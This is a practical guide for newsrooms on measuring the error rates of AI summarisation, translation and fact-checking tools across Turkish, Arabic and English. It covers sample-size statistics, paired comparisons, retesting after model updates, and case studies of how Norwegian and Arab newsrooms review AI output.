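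The EBU and BBC study offers a good model for this testing. Its organisers removed the assistants' names, briefed the journalists with examples of minor and significant problems, and told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Project teams then checked every problem a journalist had rated significant.

For each output, the raters record the type and severity of any error, and whether the system declined to answer. Suppose they read 200 summaries. One rater finds serious errors in ten and the other in eight, and six summaries are flagged by both. They agree on 194 summaries, or 97%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.65. A third journalist should settle the six disputed cases.

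The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many errors both raters missed:

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Here the estimate is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 errors in total. If all the marked errors are real, the raters have found 12 between them and have probably missed one. The formula assumes every error is equally easy to spot, but almost everyone misses some well-written errors, so the true number missed is probably higher.

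### How many items are enough

A clean result from a small test is less reassuring than it looks. If a system's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that it makes none in *n* summaries is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of a system's summaries contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in 100 summaries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A desk that finds no serious errors in 100 summaries therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 3%, which at 40 summaries a day would mean more than one serious error a day on average. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the desk would need to check about 300 summaries and find no serious errors. In general, when a check finds none, the highest rate the desk can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of summaries checked.

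Comparing two languages takes more items still. Suppose the raters find serious errors in 12 of 200 Turkish summaries (6%) and 6 of 200 English ones (3%), and the two sets come from different articles. The margin of error for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 0.041

Turkish summaries had twice as many errors in the test, a difference of 3 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a gap of 7 points.

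In *Can Artificial Intelligence Language Models Perform Fact-Checking?*, Toktay (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 50 claims from the Turkish site Teyit and 50 from the American site PolitiFact. Gemini got 38 of the Turkish claims and 33 of the American ones right, while ChatGPT got 27 right in each set. Gemini's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on the Turkish claims, but the interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 28 points and the two sets contained different claims, so the test doesn't establish that Gemini is more reliable in Turkish.

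Using the same articles in both languages removes one source of chance. Some articles are hard to summarise in any language, perhaps because they name six people with similar jobs. If the Turkish set happens to contain more of them, Turkish will look worse. When both sets contain the same articles, the hard ones count against both languages, and only the articles on which the two results differ affect the comparison:

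margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here *b* is the number of articles where only the Turkish summary had a serious error, *c* is the number where only the English one did, and *n* is the total number of articles. The table uses the same totals as before, 12 Turkish errors and 6 English ones in 200 articles.

| Articles with errors in both languages | Only in Turkish | Only in English | Difference, with 95% interval |
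|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 points (−1.1 to 7.1) |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 points (−0.4 to 6.4) |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 points (0.6 to 5.4) |

When a desk tests Turkish and English summaries of the same articles, the confidence interval for the difference in error rates is narrower the more often both summaries of an article contain errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% in Turkish and 3% in English, the desk would need about 750 articles in each language if it used different articles for each. With the same articles in both languages, it would need about 520 if half of the English errors occur on articles where the Turkish summary also fails, and about 260 if all of them do.

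Few news desks can rate that many. A test of 200 articles can still reveal a system that makes a serious error in one in ten summaries, which is the most urgent thing to find out. But it is too small to show that the system performs equally well in Turkish and English.

### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies to one version of a system. By the time the EBU and BBC published their study in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the default ChatGPT model that journalists had tested in May and June. Patron (2026) argues in *KI i redaksjonen* that newsrooms must keep control of AI tools after they buy them, with clear responsibility, routines and openness when errors get through.

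After each update or change to the prompt, the desk should rerun the old items, along with some new ones in case the old ones have entered the training data. Because both versions are tested on the same old items, the calculation for shared articles applies here too. The desk should also read the items that the previous version got right and the new one got wrong, since a better average can hide a new kind of mistake.

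A newsroom can avoid surprise updates by running a model locally. Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in the Norwegian mountain town of Røros, runs models from the French company Mistral on its own machine, so they change only when the newspaper replaces them. Its editors explain the choice in a debate article, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026). They acknowledge that local models are not always as strong, and that they have not yet built a fixed set of tests to rerun after every change, which they plan to do next.

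### Locating the cause of the errors

If a system that gives verdicts fails the test, the desk can run the same claims in three ways. In the first run, the system does its own search, as it would in daily use. In the second, the desk turns the search off and supplies the evidence. In the third, a person first translates the claims and that evidence into English. The evidence must be original documents, such as a ministry's notice, not a fact-check that already contains the verdict.

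The table gives invented results for three systems.

| Correct verdicts on 100 Turkish claims | Own search | Evidence supplied in Turkish | Claims and evidence in English | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 68 | 86 | 88 | Weak search |
| System B | 68 | 71 | 87 | Weak reading of Turkish |
| System C | 68 | 70 | 72 | Weak judgement in both languages |

System C's results could also mean that the desk's answers are wrong, so a journalist should recheck some of the claims the system missed. If the verdict on 20 of the 100 claims changes between right and wrong from one run to the next, a difference in score of less than about nine points could be due to chance.

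Running the test again with machine-translated claims and evidence shows how much of the gain from human translation would remain in practice. If System B gets 87 verdicts right with a human translation but only 78 with a machine one, it gets nine fewer right because of the machine translation.

A news desk that wants Turkish summaries of Arabic reports can trace errors by having the system summarise the original reports in Arabic and human translations of those reports in Turkish. If both sets of summaries are sound but the Turkish summaries of the Arabic originals are not, the fault lies in translating and summarising together. If the Arabic summaries are poor, the model is probably bad at interpreting or producing Arabic.

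### Matching the correction to the cause

| What the test finds | Correction to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts improve when the desk supplies evidence | Add local sources and search in more than one language | The chosen sources may be partisan or incomplete |
| Verdicts improve when the text is in English | Translate the input, or switch to a model that reads the language better | Translation can lose hearsay, attribution or negation |
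| The system misreads dialect or mislabels local claims | Fine-tune on the desk's own labelled examples | The model may learn the wording of false claims instead of checking them |
| Verdicts are poor in both languages, even with evidence | Use a different model | The new model may have other faults |
| Serious errors occur mostly in one kind of item | Keep the system away from those items | Staff may use it for them anyway |
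| A few serious errors remain everywhere | Have a person check each output against the source | The person may miss well-written errors |

A newsroom that adds local sources to a system must decide which ones to trust. Fatabyyano, an Arabic fact-checking site, is building a tool on ten years of its own fact-checks and other sources it specifies, according to DW Akademie's *AI in the Middle East*. The Turkish government tested five large models with its own datasets in April 2026 and wants its Disinformation Bulletins to become a core reference for AI systems, according to TRT World's *Türkiye targets AI misinformation with new data push* (2026). TRT World belongs to the state broadcaster. A newsroom that relied on those bulletins would be checking claims about the government against the government's own account.

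Working through English is a common stopgap. Sawab, a Lebanese fact-checking group, told DW Akademie before the country's 2025 elections that it still mostly wrote its prompts in English because its AI assistant made more mistakes in Arabic. Sawab also found that, even with English prompts, the assistant had little information about small Lebanese communities and made up confident answers when it lacked the facts. Local sources are a better remedy for this than translation.

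Sometimes a small change is enough. When Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarise meeting minutes, the model repeatedly added quotations, although the minutes had none. According to Vold, adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its answer reduced the problem. A desk that publishes no quotations from AI summaries could eliminate it with a simple program that blocks quotation marks.

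After choosing a correction, the desk needs to test it on new items. If the desk tries ten prompts on the same 100 claims and keeps the best one, that prompt's score will be partly luck. The desk can avoid this by setting aside 50 items at the start and using them only once, at the end.

### How newsrooms check AI output

The most detailed recent account of human checking is Trattner's (2026) *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, which describes Norwegian newspapers that use AI on more than 200 stories a day and have a person check each one. Trattner discloses that the owner of two of the papers helps to fund the research centre he directs.

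At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

The rejection rate doesn't show how well the second model works, because the model may have rejected some good suggestions and passed some bad ones. An Arabic or Turkish desk should test such a checker separately, since automatic judges can be much too lenient outside English.

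Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, doesn't let AI write articles but uses it to summarise finished ones. The article's reporter checks each summary, followed by an editor. The paper's development editor estimates that one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and "almost never" for invented content. A colleague at Schibsted Media, which owns the paper, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common". Neither had measured a rate, and she was speaking about AI-generated content in general, while the development editor meant summaries of a text that the reporter had just written.

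Arabic fact-checkers have mostly used AI to find claims, leaving the verdicts to people. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) describes a trial of its tools by more than 25 organisations in the Arab Fact-Checking Network. Local fact-checkers reviewed the output and labelled examples in Modern Standard Arabic and several dialects, which helped adapt the software. Of the 15 organisations that completed surveys before and after, 13 found that the tools sped up their work considerably. Twelve could check speeches live, seven of them for the first time. The surveys did not measure the tools' accuracy, and Full Fact was assessing its own product.

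According to EU Neighbours South's *AI-driven platform launched to accelerate Arabic language fact-checking*, eight fact-checking organisations were to spend a year training the model for DALIL, another Arabic platform, before others could use it. A gradual start limits the damage from early errors if someone keeps count of them.

According to The Express Tribune, Al Jazeera's news production system, The Core, includes a language model fine-tuned on the broadcaster's own archives to help with translation and summaries, and human editors oversee all editorial decisions. *Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the broadcaster's magazine Al Jazeera Journalism Review, carries a note that AI tools translated it from Arabic and that editors then revised it. Neither source gives an error rate.

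Less evidence exists about Turkish and Urdu newsrooms. *From Perceptions to Evidence* (2026) used a trained classifier to estimate that language models had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of the Turkish news it examined. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written articles would give the same figure if no newsroom used AI. The study also can't show whether an editor checked the texts. In *What AI news errors mean for Pakistani newsrooms* (November 2026), Journalism Pakistan asked whether reporters, editors, publishers or technology companies should answer for AI errors. None of these sources describes how a Turkish or Urdu newsroom checks its AI output.

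Some fact-checkers have chosen to limit their use of AI. In 2024, GhanaFact's founder said in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers* that his organisation would not use it for actual fact-checks because the tools lacked the local nuance needed. In Georgia, the fact-checking site MythDetector used a tool that matched new posts to ones it had already labelled false. The tool could match a politician's name or a media outlet but often returned posts on the wrong topic, so staff still checked the results themselves. Both accounts are more than two years old, and newer tools may do better.

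### What review costs

Checking is quick when the checker already knows the right answer. The development editor at Bergens Tidende estimates that a reporter needs a few seconds to two minutes to check the short version of their own article, and three to five minutes to write one. With 20 articles a day, that would save reporters 20 to 100 minutes a day. The editor's check takes another minute or two, though an editor would probably also read a version written by hand.

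A Turkish editor checking a summary of somebody else's Arabic report has no such advantage, because they have to read the report first. The time saved per summary is:

time saved = time to write − time to check − (share rewritten × time to write)

Suppose a bilingual journalist needs 12 minutes to write a Turkish summary of an Arabic text, or 8 minutes to check the machine's version against the Arabic, and has to rewrite one in ten from scratch. Rewriting adds an average of 1.2 minutes per summary, so the tool saves 12 − 8 − 1.2, or 2.8 minutes. If a proper check takes 11 minutes, the tool wastes time. The desk could check more quickly by reading only the Turkish, but would then miss most changes of meaning.

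Testing also takes a lot of staff time for a small paper. Two journalists who each rate 200 Turkish and 200 English summaries at five minutes apiece need about 67 hours between them, excluding translation. Small papers may also be unfamiliar with the rules. *Opplever ofte at ingen i redaksjonen vet* (Silvola, 2026) reports that the adviser who helps Norwegian newspapers with AI believes awareness of AI guidelines is lowest in local newsrooms. The Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive* reports that some journalists in the Philippines have had to share paid accounts for transcription tools, which are practically useless for regional languages.

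Small newsrooms could share the testing. An adviser at Faktisk Verifiserbar, a Norwegian fact-checking cooperative, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms in small language areas should cooperate on methods instead of competing. If eight desks each contributed 25 articles and rated them in both languages, they would have the full 200, and each would spend a little over eight hours rating. They would need to agree on what counts as a serious error, and each should still try the system on its own local stories.

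Newsrooms that rely on a shared tool can lose access to it. The Arab network's members lost access to Full Fact's software in 2025 after Google cut its funding, and many told Full Fact that their work had suffered. A small desk should make sure it can still do the job without the tool.

### Whether reviewers catch fluent errors

Human review misses some errors, even at large newspapers. *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists it among many published AI mistakes. Nobody had said the invented quotations at Fjell-Ljom either, though their content was not exactly wrong. An editor who checks only whether a statement sounds right will tend to miss such errors.

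Translation can make a tool's biases harder to see. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* warns of biases that non-experts may not notice, such as the assumption that doctors are men. When a tool translates the gender-neutral Turkish pronoun *o* as "he", nothing in the English looks odd. The same review covers research on 97 newsroom policies and finds that they rarely give practical guidance on tools from outside companies.

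A desk can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. For example, it can change one detail in each of 20 accurate summaries and mix them into the ordinary queue, while someone makes sure that any the reviewers miss aren't published. If the reviewers catch 14, they have caught 70%, but with only 20 summaries the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted errors should include small ones, such as a missing "reportedly", because editors already notice obvious ones, such as a wrong country.

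The result shows how many errors would reach readers:

published error rate = system's error rate × (1 − share caught)

If 6% of summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of them, 1.8% of published summaries will still contain one. At 40 summaries a day, that is about five flawed summaries a week. Halving the system's error rate would have the same effect as raising the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 85%, so a desk can compare the cost of a better model with the cost of slower checking.

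The need for review also limits how many languages a newsroom can safely publish in. The editor-in-chief of Arab News, a Saudi newspaper in English, has promoted a tool that instantly translates into up to 50 languages, according to Gulf News' *BRIDGE Summit*. Few newsrooms have staff who can read that many between them. If nobody on staff can check a translation against its source, the newsroom can hire an outside reader, limit the tool to low-risk text such as sports fixtures, or leave that language out.
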